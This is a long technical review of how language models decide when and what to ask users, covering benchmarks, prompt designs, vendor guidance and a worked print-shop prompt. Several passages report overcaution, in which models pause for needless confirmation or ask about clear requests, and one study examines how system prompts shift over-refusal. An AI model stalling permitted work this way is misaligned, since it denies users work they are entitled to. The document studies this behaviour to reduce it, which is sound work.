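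Another test measured how well each method separated inputs where clarification would improve the answer from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. IntentSim scored between 0.50 and 0.63 across six combinations of model and task. It scored highest in four of them, but none of the methods did well. IntentSim also depends on realistic simulated replies. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* warns that results suffer if the simulator misses a plausible option, and a model that has overlooked an interpretation is unlikely to simulate a user who meant it.

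Asking the model how confident it is would take much less computation, but confidence in an answer differs from confidence about what the user wants. In an example from Zhang and Choi, a user asks who won the US Open and the model replies with Novak Djokovic, but the user meant the women's singles, which Coco Gauff won. The model could be quite sure about Djokovic and still need to ask which event the user meant. It could also be unsure about the village without having any reason to ask the user a question.

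Zhang and Choi tested two signals of this sort that take little compute: the probability the model assigned to its own answer, and its response to "Is a follow-up question needed here?" On factual questions with GPT-3 they scored 0.59 and 0.54, against 0.63 for IntentSim. On translation the yes/no check scored 0.37, worse than chance, though the sentences it ranked highest were good ones to ask about. Neither signal is quite the same as a stated confidence of 80%. But in Su and Cardie's experiments most models labelled many clear questions ambiguous, which is another reason for doubt.

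### Comparing the answers of several models

Samples from one model can agree because the model strongly tends to read a phrase one way. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) therefore sends each request to five different models: DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B, GLM-4-32B, Kimi K2 and Ling-flash-2.0. The system groups their answers by meaning and calculates the entropy across the groups. If four answers agree and one differs, the entropy is 0.72 bits, just above the threshold of about 0.65, so the system flags the request as unclear.

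Yang and colleagues compared this with sampling one model repeatedly. On IN3, a set of mostly vague instructions, 88% of requests needed clarification. Sampling one model flagged 34% of all requests, and comparing five models flagged 73%. On CLAMBER, a broader benchmark in which half the requests needed clarification, the figures were 31% and 61%. Comparing five models came closer to the true rate on both benchmarks, but these figures don't show whether the flagged requests were the ones that needed clarification.

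For some kinds of request, disagreement among models is also a poor sign that the request is unclear. Five models asked for a poem about autumn will write five different poems, however clear the request. Yang and colleagues therefore have another model judge whether the request lacks important information, and a further model settle any conflict between that judgment and the disagreement signal. The two signals conflicted on 52% of the training requests, which suggests that they measure rather different things.

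CLAIM uses the same entropy to choose a question. DeepSeek-V3 writes three candidate questions, each about a different missing detail, and a simulated reply to each one. The five models then answer the request again with each question and reply added, and the system keeps the question that reduces the entropy most. If the first answers split 2–2–1, the entropy is 1.52 bits. A question that leads all five models to agree reduces it by 1.52 bits, while one that leaves a 4–1 split reduces it by 0.80. Each question has only one simulated reply, so CLAIM measures the reduction from that reply, not the average over replies users might give.

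The procedure can take 25 model calls for one request. Yang and colleagues use it only to prepare about 10,000 training examples for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, which then makes the decision in a single call. To test whether choosing questions by entropy helps, they trained one version on questions chosen that way and another on questions chosen without entropy. On IN3, the entropy-trained version asked about the right missing detail 72% of the time, compared with 51% for the other. On CLAMBER, the figures were 62% and 45%. Another model judged which detail was right, but the gap is large and appeared on all three test sets.

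The finished model was less impressive at deciding whether to ask. After a further round of training, it decided correctly on about 65% of CLAMBER requests, where always asking would score 50%. On IN3 it decided correctly on about 87%, slightly below the 88% that always asking would score. A developer who looks only at accuracy on a set like IN3 could easily mistake constant asking for good judgement.

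### Methods that choose the question

The simplest way to choose a question is to let the model do it. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), Belinda Li, Alex Tamkin and colleagues called this *generative active task elicitation*. GPT-4 interviews a person about a task, such as recommending articles, using open questions, yes/no questions or invented borderline cases. Borderline cases are useful because people can often judge an example more easily than they can state a rule. The model then uses the conversation to predict what the person would want in new cases. People's replies were often more informative than prompts they wrote themselves, and people reported that the interview took less effort and raised points they had not thought of. However, the method does not calculate whether a question is a good one.

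*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa et al., 2024) uses a statistical model to choose which question to ask. A language model first lists features that might matter to the user, such as an article's topic or length. The statistical model keeps a probability distribution over how much the user cares about each feature and picks the comparison with the highest expected information gain. The language model then phrases that comparison in ordinary words. In studies with people, the combined method beat both a language model alone and the statistical method without a language model. However, it can learn only about the features on its list.

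Choudhury and colleagues' method, BED-LLM, needs no list of features. It stands for Bayesian experimental design with large language models, and repeats five steps:

1. **List the possibilities.** The model suggests a varied set of candidate meanings. The method discards any that conflict with the user's earlier replies and treats the rest as equally likely.
2. **Suggest questions.** The model writes several multiple-choice questions, often with an instruction to divide the candidates roughly evenly.
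3. **Predict the replies.** For each candidate and each question, the model estimates the probability of each reply.
4. **Ask the best question.** The method calculates the information gain from those probabilities and asks the question with the highest gain.
5. **Update.** It adds the reply to the record and starts again.

Choudhury and colleagues tested six models on 20 Questions, with a language model answering the questions. On average, BED-LLM raised the success rate by 37 percentage points compared with telling the model to ask an informative question. The table shows the percentage of 100 targets of each kind that GPT-4o identified, including results for versions of BED-LLM that lack one part.

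| Method, with GPT-4o | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ask an informative question | 45 | 45 | 34 |
| The same, with reasoning before each question | 62 | 63 | 49 |
| Most even split of the candidates | 83 | 63 | 40 |
| BED-LLM | 93 | 86 | 64 |
| BED-LLM, but the model picks the question by its own judgement | 70 | 50 | 42 |
| BED-LLM without discarding conflicting candidates | 25 | 52 | 19 |

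The most surprising result, in the last row, is that GPT-4o often suggested candidates that earlier replies had already ruled out, and calculating information gain over a bad list was sometimes worse than not calculating it at all. A good first step for anyone building a simpler version is to check each candidate against what the user has said. The second-to-last row shows that GPT-4o could write good questions but was not good at picking the best one.

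Unlike a user's request, the parlour game has a definite answer, the player gets 20 questions without penalty, and every mistake is equally bad. Assuming that the remaining candidates are equally likely also suits the game better than ordinary requests, where one reading is often much more likely than the others. In the opening example, this assumption would change the probabilities from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.5 each and raise the apparent value of the question from 3 points to 5. A developer who uses the method for clarification should probably keep some estimate of which readings are common.

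Choudhury and colleagues also tried a more open-ended task. The model asked 200 simulated users five questions each about their taste in films, then recommended ten films to each. BED-LLM's recommendations got higher ratings than those of a model given only an instruction, but the advantage was smaller than in the game. The advantage was clearest when the model asking and the model playing the user came from different families. That is encouraging, since real users will not reply the way the asking model predicts either.

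### Finding the one missing fact

In most conversations it is hard to say which question was the right one. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) avoids this by using puzzles that lack exactly one necessary fact. "Janet had some eggs and ate one. How many eggs does she have now?" is a simple example, since the only useful question is how many she had at the start. The model sees a list of possible questions and has to pick one that would make the puzzle solvable. In the value-of-information formula, a right choice has full value and any other has none.

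The models date from 2024 and early 2025. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model picked a correct question when prompted without worked examples or an instruction to reason first.

| Model | School maths, in words | School maths, as equations | Logic | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 91 | 98 | 50 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 85 | 97 | 37 | 47 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91 | 95 | 30 | 8 |
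| GPT-4o | 87 | 97 | 27 | 24 |

The logic puzzles consist of rules about an imaginary person, such as "If Alice is jittery and strange, then Alice is stubborn", and the planning puzzles involve stacking blocks. Both have around 40 possible questions on average, compared with three or four for the maths problems. A simple search program that works through the rules to a depth of ten steps finds a correct question for almost all the logic puzzles and 94% of the planning puzzles. The difficulty is therefore keeping track of many connected facts.

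Li, Kim and Wang also checked whether the models failed because they couldn't solve the puzzles, by keeping only those that a model could solve once it had the missing fact. GPT-4o could solve 2,275 of the 7,500 planning puzzles when given that fact, but it picked the right question for just 33% of those. So for GPT-4o, at least, solving a problem and working out what is missing from it were different skills.

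Scores hardly changed in logic, but this is weaker evidence than it appears, because the answers were only true or false and a puzzle counted if the model solved just one of several completed versions. GPT-4o passed this test on all 1,150 logic puzzles, so the check removed none of them. Models have become much better at logic and planning since these tests, so the scores are out of date.

### When several facts are missing

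Real requests often lack more than one fact, and choosing the best single question can then fail. Suppose a user asks whether two colleagues work in the same city, and each is equally likely to be in London or New York. Learning where one of them works doesn't help by itself, because the chance that they share a city is still 50%, but learning where both work answers the user's question. A model that asked a question only if it was worth asking on its own would ask neither, so it would need to consider the two questions together.

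*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MT-InfoSeek, which extends the QuestBench approach to puzzles of this sort. Its 5,251 problems cover maths, logic, gene regulation, medical diagnosis and 20 Questions. For most of them, Huang and colleagues know the smallest set of facts needed to determine the answer, so they can check whether a model asked for those facts and whether it stopped too early.

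The models seldom mistook an incomplete logic puzzle for a complete one, but they underestimated how many facts were missing, and the error grew as more facts were missing. Even when told the number, they rarely picked out exactly the right set if a puzzle lacked two or more facts. Across the five subjects, models tended to stop asking before they had enough information to answer.

In the logic puzzles, models did better when they read each reply before asking the next question than when they asked the same number of questions at once. This is a reason for caution about agents that bundle their questions into one message, though the puzzles didn't account for the burden of extra turns on the user. A bad first question did little harm if the second was good. When many facts were missing, the better models kept finding useful questions throughout.

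In 20 Questions experiments that included GPT-5-mini, models quickly found the right broad category but struggled to separate the last few similar candidates. Models that asked equally informative questions could differ a lot in accuracy because some used the replies better. A test that counts only correct final answers can miss both problems. Huang and colleagues note that on MediQ, a medical benchmark, a 30-billion-parameter model answers about 60–70% of cases correctly without asking anything.

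### Clarifying what the user said or probing for what they didn't

In a puzzle, the model knows what it is trying to find out, but a person who wants a website may not have thought about many of the decisions involved. *REQELICITGYM* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models interview such a person, using 101 website projects. Each project begins with a short request, such as one for a site that searches stocks and generates reports. A simulated user has about six further requirements and reveals each one only when the model asks a relevant question. The model asks one question at a time, up to 20, and decides when to stop.

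Without reasoning first, none of the seven models found even a third of the hidden requirements. DeepSeek V3.2 did best with 32%, followed by Kimi K2.5 with 19%. GPT-5.2 found 13% although it nearly always used all 20 turns, and Claude Opus 4.5 found 8% in about six turns. The models found almost none of the requirements about visual style. They could have asked about colours and layout in any project, so they mostly missed these requirements because they didn't think to ask.

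Jin and colleagues labelled a question as clarifying if it was about something the user had already mentioned, and as probing if it explored something new or more detailed. For every model, probing questions uncovered a hidden requirement more often than clarifying questions did. The table gives results for four of the models, again run without reasoning first.

| Model | Clarifying questions | Share that found a requirement | Probing questions | Share that found a requirement |
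|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 23 | 4% | 414 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 29% | 109 | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24 | 5% | 275 | 47% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19 | 6% | 238 | 50% |

This result is weaker evidence against clarifying questions than it looks. Claude's 29% is two questions out of seven. The test also favours probing questions, because the hidden requirements are by design things that the first request left out or barely mentioned. The model that judged each turn was told to check whether a question targets a hidden requirement only if it is a probing question, so a clarifying question could target one and get no credit. The counts are also puzzling, because 20 turns in each of 101 interviews should have given GPT-5.2 about 2,000 questions, not 437.

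The result still makes sense for this kind of work, because when a user has left out most of what matters, asking about the few words they did write will not uncover the rest. A request like the one about the tax table is different, because the user knows which year they want and only needs to be asked.

Letting the models reason before each question made their questions better but did not reliably make the interviews more complete. The share of GPT-5.2's probing questions that found something rose from 22% to 43%, but the model stopped after about eight turns instead of 20, and the share of requirements it found fell from 13% to 11%. DeepSeek V3.2 went from finding 32% of the requirements to 19%, apparently for the same reason. By the rule at the start of this section, both models stopped too soon, assuming that a website missing most of its requirements is worse for the user than a few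 more minutes of questions.

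## Writing the instruction to ask

Instructions that get a model to ask questions range from a simple order to ask every time, to a separate tool with rules for its use. More precise instructions give the developer more control over when the model asks and what it asks about. The sample prompts below are for an imaginary print shop whose chat assistant takes orders. They only illustrate wording and have not been tested.

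### Asking first every time

> I want to order a brochure. Ask me one question at a time until you can give me a price, then give it.

White, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *A Prompt Pattern Catalog to Enhance Prompt Engineering with ChatGPT*, call this the *flipped interaction* pattern because the model, not the user, leads the conversation. The prompt states a goal (a price) and when to stop asking (once the model can work out the price). It can also set the number of questions per message. Otherwise, ChatGPT might ask one question at a time or ten. White and colleagues advise users to include whatever they already know, since the model may otherwise guess instead of asking. They tried their prompts on ChatGPT but did not measure how well they worked.

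Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* recommends much the same thing to people who use Claude to write software. In its sample prompt, the user asks Claude to interview them about anything ambiguous, one question at a time, and to prioritise questions whose answers would change the architecture, meaning the program's overall design. Prioritising these questions is sensible because a user who loses interest after a few questions will at least have answered the important ones.

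*First Ask Then Answer* (Fu and Du, 2025) turned the idea into a template, FATA, that a developer can wrap around any request. It tells the model to think like an expert in the field, ask for any missing key information, and give its advice after the user replies. The model puts all its questions in one message, with examples to help the user answer. If nothing important is missing, it should answer straight away. When given the template with the request "How to manage my diabetes?", the model asked about blood sugar, medication, diet, exercise and working hours.

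Fu and Du tested FATA on 300 deliberately incomplete requests from 12 fields. OpenAI's o4-mini answered each request as written, then again after asking FATA's questions and getting replies from a simulated user. It also answered an expert's version of the request that included the user's full background. Three other models scored the answers on nine qualities, such as relevance and clarity. The table gives the weighted totals, apparently out of 10.

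| Judge | Request as written | With FATA | With full background |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 5.95 | 8.55 | 8.37 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 6.71 | 8.56 | 8.32 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 6.01 | 8.86 | 8.41 |

FATA raised the scores by 28% to 47%, but the test was biased towards it because the judges saw each user's profile and gave marks for using it. Answers written without the profile were bound to score lower. FATA also beat the answers written with full background, which Fu and Du had intended as an upper limit. The simulated user may have invented helpful details, or the judges may have liked the style of FATA's answers. Because every request was incomplete, the test could not measure whether the model obeys the instruction to answer directly when nothing is missing.

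Li and colleagues got the opposite result when most requests were clear. They tested several prompts on Qwen2.5-7B using PACIFIC, a set of questions about company accounts in which only 16% of the questions are ambiguous. Their version of FATA was a fixed template that made the model ask something every time. With this template, the model scored 0.177 on F1, which here measures the word overlap between its answer and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 1. The model scored 0.312 when it answered directly.

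The two experiments differ in several ways. Fu and Du's users wanted personal advice, which improves with almost any extra detail, while a question about accounts usually has one correct figure. Fu and Du's simulated user answered whatever the model asked, but the one in the PACIFIC test, described earlier, pushed back on vague questions, which a small model like Qwen2.5-7B often asks. Li and colleagues' fixed template also gave the model no way to skip the clarifying question.

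Neither study varied these things one at a time, but Li and colleagues' other two datasets suggest that the mix of requests matters. On AbgCoQA, which has questions about short passages and is 22% ambiguous, FATA again scored lower than answering directly, 0.228 to 0.320. On AmbigNQ, which is 79% ambiguous, it scored slightly higher, with 7.6% of answers exactly right against 5.8%, a difference of only nine questions out of 500.

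An instruction to ask questions first therefore suits a service where nearly every request leaves out information the assistant needs, such as one that draws up diet plans. At the print shop, it would also make the assistant question a customer who only wants to know when the shop closes.

### Asking only under a stated condition

> If two likely readings of an order would lead to different prices, ask the customer which one they mean. Otherwise, take the order.

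A condition like this should prevent needless questions, as long as the model can tell when it applies. The loosest version just lets the model choose. In *Prompting and Evaluating Large Language Models for Proactive Dialogues*, Deng, Liao and colleagues (2023) told the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that it could either answer or ask a clarifying question. On AbgCoQA, people judged 18% of its questions helpful, up from none with an ordinary prompt, but on PACIFIC the figure stayed at zero.

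Wording the condition for asking more carefully may not make the model better at telling when to ask. The best evidence comes from a related problem, getting models to refuse dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models the same requests under many different system prompts. Some prompts were vague ("prioritize safety"), some stated exact conditions, and some added a default for doubtful cases.

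They analysed the results with signal detection theory, which separates how well someone tells two things apart from how readily they say yes. The same method works for clarifying questions. If *H* is the ask rate on unclear requests and *F* the ask rate on clear ones, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

where *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher *d′* means that the model separates the two kinds of request better. A lower *c* means that it asks more readily about everything.

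The model in the earlier example asked about 30% of unclear requests and 10% of clear ones, which gives a *d′* of 0.76 and a *c* of 0.90. If a new prompt raised the two rates to 60% and 31%, the model would ask more often but be no better at telling when it should. Its *c* would fall to 0.12, while its *d′* would barely change, at about 0.75. Selectivity would rise from 20 points to 29, which could be mistaken for better judgement. A developer may still want the new prompt if the extra useful questions are worth the extra useless ones.

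Gupta and Tanwisuth found that every model refused more readily when told to prioritise refusing than when told to prioritise answering. The prompts had much less effect on how well the models distinguished dangerous requests from harmless ones, which depended mainly on the model. More exact instructions made the models refuse more but did not reliably make them more accurate.

Refusing and asking are different decisions, and an unclear request may be easier or harder to spot than a dangerous one. The three proprietary models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were also tested on only 28 to 30 requests each in this part of the study. Still, a developer who adds "if in doubt, ask" can expect more questions about clear requests too.

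A condition can at least direct the questions to where mistakes do the most harm, even if the model gets no better at recognising ambiguity. In its guide to GPT-5, OpenAI recommends a different threshold for each tool. A shopping agent should need much less doubt to check with the user before paying than before searching. A coding agent should check before deleting a file even when it has little doubt, but hardly ever before looking through one. The print shop's instruction might be "Before sending a job to press, ask about anything you are unsure of."

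### Reasoning before choosing

> Before you reply, write down what the customer might mean and whether the difference matters for the job. Then choose ASK or ANSWER.

Deng and colleagues call this *Proactive Chain-of-Thought*, or ProCoT. A chain of thought is reasoning a model writes out before its answer. The table compares ProCoT with simply offering GPT-3.5 Turbo the choice. The "decision" columns give a different F1 from the one above. It runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of necessary questions the model asked with the share of its questions that were necessary. The "helpful" columns give the percentage of questions that people judged helpful.

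| Prompt | AbgCoQA: decision | AbgCoQA: helpful | PACIFIC: decision | PACIFIC: helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose | 22.0 | 17.6 | 19.4 | 0.0 |
| Reason, then choose | 23.8 | 32.4 | 28.0 | 26.7 |
| Reason, then choose, with one example | 27.9 | 45.9 | 27.7 | 35.8 |
| Best system trained for the task | 23.6 | 56.0 | 86.9 | 80.1 |

Reasoning improved the models' questions far more than their decisions about whether to ask. On AbgCoQA, the share of helpful questions nearly doubled, while the decision score barely changed. On PACIFIC's financial questions, prompting performed far worse than a system trained for the task. When Deng and colleagues examined 100 of the failures there, 30% asked about the wrong thing and 23% were too vague. They suspect that the model knew too little about finance to be precise. Reasoning barely helped the open model Vicuna-13B unless the prompt also included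 an example.

Li and colleagues tried a similar prompt on Qwen2.5-7B three years later. It follows ReAct, a method in which a model alternates between thinking and acting, and here the actions were to ask or to answer. The prompt scored 0.481 on PACIFIC, well above the 0.312 for answering directly, but the model asked for clarification on 33% of the ambiguous requests and 41% of the clear ones, a selectivity of −8 points.

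The questions probably don't explain the higher score. The model's answers averaged 0.418 when it asked a question. It asked on roughly 40% of requests, so the answers it gave without asking must have averaged about 0.52. The model may have asked mostly about harder requests, which would lower the 0.418 average. But the simplest explanation is that thinking first helped it read the accounts, whether or not it asked a question. A developer who saw only the overall score could easily attribute the improvement to the questions.

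Li and colleagues concluded that prompting was not enough and trained the model instead. This conclusion is fair for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, but they did not try these prompts on any of the leading models of 2026.

### Naming the kind of ambiguity first

> Decide which of these applies to the order: a term has two meanings; a detail is missing; the customer may need something broader than they asked for. Explain why, then write a question that deals with it.

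A model told to reason about ambiguity may reason about the wrong thing, so some prompts give it a short list of ambiguity types. The three types in the sample come from *Clarifying Ambiguities* (Tang, Soulier and Guigue, 2025), which calls its method AT-CoT, for *ambiguity type chain of thought*. Depending on the type, the next step is to settle the meaning of the request, narrow it or widen it. For the search "mirror effect in small room", the model reasoned that the user might want something more specific or more general, then wrote questions about where to place mirrors and about decorating small rooms.

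Tang and colleagues tried four prompts on Llama-3-8B. The table shows how closely the model's best question for each search matched one written by a person, on a scale where 100 means the two are identical. Qulac and ClariQ are the search datasets described earlier, and RaoCQ comes from posts on Stack Exchange.

| Prompt | Qulac | ClariQ | RaoCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a question | 77.9 | 79.3 | 60.0 |
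| The same, with the list of types | 77.0 | 78.8 | 59.9 |
| Reason, then write a question | 79.2 | 80.0 | 60.5 |
| Choose a type and explain, then write a question | 80.6 | 82.0 | 62.4 |

The list helped only when the model had to use it. The gains are small but appear in all three datasets, though they are harder to find in actual searches. On one set of web topics, the top ten results scored 0.123 on a standard quality measure when the model asked no question. One question from the plainest prompt, with a simulated user's reply, raised the score to 0.232, and one from AT-CoT raised it to 0.244, so nearly all the benefit came from asking a reasonable question. A second and third question made the results on these topics slightly worse.

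AT-CoT always asks, so these results don't show whether naming a type of ambiguity helps a model decide when to ask. Tang and colleagues also intended their three types for search engines. The print shop would do better with a list drawn from its past mistakes, such as misunderstanding customers who say "A4 leaflet" and mean an A4 sheet folded to a smaller size.

### Showing examples

> If a customer writes "200 flyers for Saturday", ask whether they want colour or black and white. If they write "200 colour flyers, A5, for Saturday", take the order. If they ask "What time do you close?", answer.

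Examples show the model when to ask, which may be hard to describe in a rule. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *CLAMBER*, a benchmark of about 12,000 requests in eight categories, from words with two meanings to missing dates. They gave five models one unclear example and one clear one, with or without reasoning. The table gives their results, in percentages, for ChatGPT, which ran GPT-3.5 Turbo at the time. Guessing would score about 50% in the first column.

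| Prompt | Correctly judged whether a request was unclear | Helpful questions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 54 | 46 |
| With reasoning | 57 | 50 |
| With two examples | 52 | 52 |
| With both | 54 | 53 |

As with ProCoT, the questions improved but the decision about whether to ask barely did. ChatGPT needed about 12 examples to judge requests better than it did with none. Reasoning and examples made some smaller models worse. Llama 2 13B fell from 55% to 51% with reasoning and to 47% with examples, and became more confident in its wrong judgements.

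Zhang and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT picked up superficial patterns from the examples, which they had chosen at random. Two random requests can differ in length, topic and many other ways unrelated to clarity. The print shop's first two examples differ only in the missing details, which should make the model less likely to pick up on an irrelevant difference. CLAMBER did not test this, and all five of its models are now long out of date.

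Examples seem a safer way to improve the questions themselves. In Tang and colleagues' early trials, prompts with examples always produced better questions than prompts without, so the team included examples in all four versions. Some of the examples should show clear requests answered without a question. If every example ends in a question, the model may ask one every time.

### Giving the model a tool for asking

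> Use ask_customer only for a choice that the customer has to make. Offer two to four options and put the usual one first. If nobody replies within ten minutes, save the order as a draft.

A developer can also give an agent a tool that sends questions to the user, such as the AskUserQuestion tool Anthropic provides to Claude. Claude writes the question and the possible answers, the application displays them, and the work pauses until the user responds. Picking an option takes less effort than typing a reply, and having to list options should also discourage questions like "Could you provide more context?"

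The model still needs instructions for when to use the tool. OpenClaw's *Ask user*, from the documentation for an open-source agent, limits it to decisions that belong to the user and are holding up the work. The agent should prefer one question, never ask more than three, and put its recommended option first. It should not use the tool to ask for permission to proceed or confirmation of its own plan. If the question expires unanswered, the agent proceeds on its best judgement. That is fine for a draft but risky for a print run, so the sample prompt above tells the assistant to save the order instead.

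Pausing for an answer wastes time when the model has other work to do. OpenAI's *Async tool calling* describes tools that let a model continue before the result arrives. With a question tool that works this way, GPT-6.2 can ask the user something and keep working on whatever doesn't depend on the reply. For example, the print shop's assistant could ask about paper and check the resolution of the customer's photos while it waits.

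A tool also makes questions easier to count, since every use leaves a record. The developer doesn't need another model to find questions in the text, as Su and Cardie did, though the model may still ask some questions in ordinary prose. None of this documentation reports how often models use the tools or whether their questions help.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic advise

OpenAI's developer guides have mostly been about getting agents to ask fewer questions. The GPT-5 guide, released in August 2025, includes a prompt for long tasks that tells the model never to stop when it is uncertain. The model should instead proceed on the most reasonable assumption and record it for the user to read afterwards.

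The same guide describes how the makers of Cursor, a code editor, dealt with GPT-5's tendency to stop and check with the user. They told the model that users would see its edits as proposed changes, which they could reject. This made mistakes easier to undo, so the model had less reason to ask. Cursor's prompt also had an older instruction to be thorough and use "additional tool calls or clarifying questions as needed". It had worked well with earlier models but made GPT-5 search far too much on small tasks, so they toned it down.

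Singh and Okcular (2025), in *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide*, worried more about confident answers to unclear requests. Their prompt for OpenAI's December 2025 model says to point out the ambiguity, then either ask one to three precise questions or give two or three interpretations with labelled assumptions. For web research, they recommend that the model cover every plausible meaning without asking any questions.

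In 2026, with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI was again trying to make its models ask fewer questions. Its guide, *Using GPT-6*, says the model is more likely than earlier ones to ask rather than assume, and may stop when the user expects it to continue. One suggested prompt tells it to treat phrases like "can you" and "help me" as instructions to do the work. Another tells it to finish everything it already has permission to do before asking, so that the user has a finished result to approve. The guide also says that unclear or conflicting guidance in instruction files causes some pauses, and suggests having the model name the file and quote the line that made it stop.

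OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* gives the clearest rule. The model should make reasonable, reversible assumptions and state them. It should stop to check with the user only if the task's scope changes significantly, the model can't proceed, the user has a decision to make, or the next step is destructive or irreversible.

These guides report what OpenAI noticed while working with its models, but they don't say how often the models asked questions. They also deal largely with agents on long tasks, so they don't contradict Su and Cardie's finding that older models almost never asked about short factual questions. The guides show how quickly a prompt can go out of date, since an instruction to ask more, written for GPT-4o, could make GPT-6 Astra ask so often that it becomes tiresome.

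Claude's behaviour has also changed between versions. Anthropic's *Get the most from Claude Opus 4.6* warns that the model may go ahead without asking for confirmation, and advises users who want to review its actions to say so at the start. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* says that this later model may need new prompts, and that deep into long sessions it occasionally stops to ask permission when it already has enough information to continue. For agents that run unattended, Anthropic suggests a reminder that nobody is watching and that a question "will block the work". A prompt can also tell an agent that its user is nearby, or how busy they are.

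Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, gives advice on individual models before general techniques. The same caution applies when moving a prompt from Claude or GPT to Gemini. It is best to start with a plain conditional instruction and measure both ask rates before borrowing a line that another company wrote to correct its own model.

### Asking, assuming or answering every reading

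An instruction to ask works better if it also tells the model what to do with unclear requests that don't deserve a question. The main alternatives are to state an assumption and to answer every reading. None of the experiments above compared all three on the same requests, so the choice rests on the reasoning about costs in the previous section. The print shop might divide its requests like this:

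| Request | Reply | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "How much are 100 business cards?" | Give the matt and gloss prices | Both fit in one sentence |
| "Do me a proof of this menu" | Use standard paper and say so | The customer can change it before printing |
| "Print and bind my thesis" | Ask whether they want hard or soft covers | The prices differ a lot, and nobody can unbind a book |

If an order leaves two details open and each has three options, covering every interpretation means pricing nine combinations. The model could instead ask two questions, or assume the usual option for both details and reply once. Singh and Okcular don't explain why they prefer full coverage for web research, but a long report has room for several interpretations, and its reader may be away from the computer and unable to answer questions.

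When the model states an assumption matters too. The GPT-5 prompt tells it to do so after finishing the work, which is acceptable when the user can still reject the work. Otherwise the model should state the assumption before giving the result, in words the customer will understand. For example, "I've assumed 130 gsm silk" won't help someone who has never bought paper.

### Revising a prompt step by step

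The print shop's developer might start with one line and add to it as problems appear.

1. **"Ask clarifying questions before you answer."** The assistant questions everyone, including the customer who wants to know when the shop closes.
2. **"If a request is ambiguous, ask a clarifying question."** This gives the model a condition, but leaves it to decide what counts as ambiguous. A model that calls most clear questions ambiguous, as GPT-4o did in Su and Cardie's test, would still ask far too much.
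3. **"Ask only if the likely answers would change the price, the product or the delivery date."** The assistant now ignores differences that don't matter. But it asks for the page size, which is in the file the customer has just uploaded.
4. **"First check the conversation, the uploaded file and past orders."** This removes questions the assistant can answer for itself. Some of the rest are too vague, such as "Could you tell me more about your order?"
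5. **"Ask about one detail at a time and name the options."** Customers can now reply in a word. However, the assistant guesses at smaller details, like the paper, without telling anyone.
6. **"For other unclear details, use our standard option and say which one you chose."** Customers can now correct a wrong guess. But one of them goes to bed without answering a question about colour, and the assistant prints 5,000 leaflets in black and white.
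7. **"Never send a job to press while a question is open."** The order waits until the customer replies.

The complete prompt is still short:

> You take orders for a print shop. Before asking the customer anything, check the conversation, the uploaded file and their past orders. Ask a question only if the likely answers would change the price, the product or the delivery date. Ask about one detail at a time, starting with the most important, and name the options, as in "Colour for £60, or black and white for £24?" For other unclear details, use our standard option, say which one you chose, and continue. Never send a job to press while a question is open. If the customer does not reply, save the order as a draft.

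After each change, the developer should rerun the matched pairs of clear and unclear requests and check how often the model asks about each kind. If a new line raises both rates, the model is probably just asking more often, whether or not the request is clear. A line that changes neither rate can be removed. With a model that already asks readily, such as GPT-6 Astra, it may be better to start with the last two paragraphs and add the others only if testing shows they are needed.

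## Having the model question itself before it answers

The print shop's assistant can settle some questions by itself, by looking in a file or thinking for a moment. Self-questioning is meant for questions like these. Researchers developed it to help models with hard problems, and most of their experiments involve no user.

### Breaking a question into smaller ones

Take the question "Who was prime minister of the United Kingdom when the director of *Jaws* was born?" A model may know every fact it needs and still get this wrong if it tries to answer in one go. In 2022 Press and colleagues published a prompt for such questions called Self-Ask. A few worked examples show the model a fixed layout, which it then follows:

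1. It writes that it needs follow-up questions.
2. It asks who directed *Jaws*, and answers Steven Spielberg.
3. It asks when Spielberg was born, and answers 18 December 1946.
4. It asks who was prime minister then, and answers Clement Attlee.
5. It gives Attlee as the final answer.

Self-Ask takes one model call, because the model writes the questions and answers as a single text. A developer can also pause the model after each follow-up question and have a search engine answer it. With three follow-up questions, this takes four model calls and three searches. In the original experiments, GPT-3 answered multi-step questions more accurately with Self-Ask than with ordinary chain-of-thought prompts.

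Self-Ask works through its sub-questions in sequence, so an early mistake carries through to the end. *The Art of Socratic Questioning* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm that revisits a question when the model is unsure. The model first answers the question and rates its confidence as high, medium or low. If its confidence is high, it keeps the answer. Otherwise it writes simpler sub-questions and handles each the same way. It then rewrites each sub-question and its answer as a statement, called a hint, and uses the hints to retry the parent question.

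Two limits keep this from going on forever. One caps the depth, meaning the levels of sub-questions, and the other caps the turns, meaning how often the model returns to a question. At either limit, the model has to accept the answer it has. With both limits set at two, the *Jaws* question might go like this:

| Call | Job | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answer the main question | Attlee, medium confidence |
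| 2 | Write sub-questions | When was the director of *Jaws* born? Who was prime minister in the 1940s, and when? |
| 3 | Answer the first one | 1946, medium confidence |
| 4 | Write a sub-question | Who directed *Jaws*? |
| 5 | Answer it | Steven Spielberg, high confidence |
| 6 | Make a hint | Steven Spielberg directed *Jaws*. |
| 7 | Answer the birth question again | 18 December 1946, high confidence |
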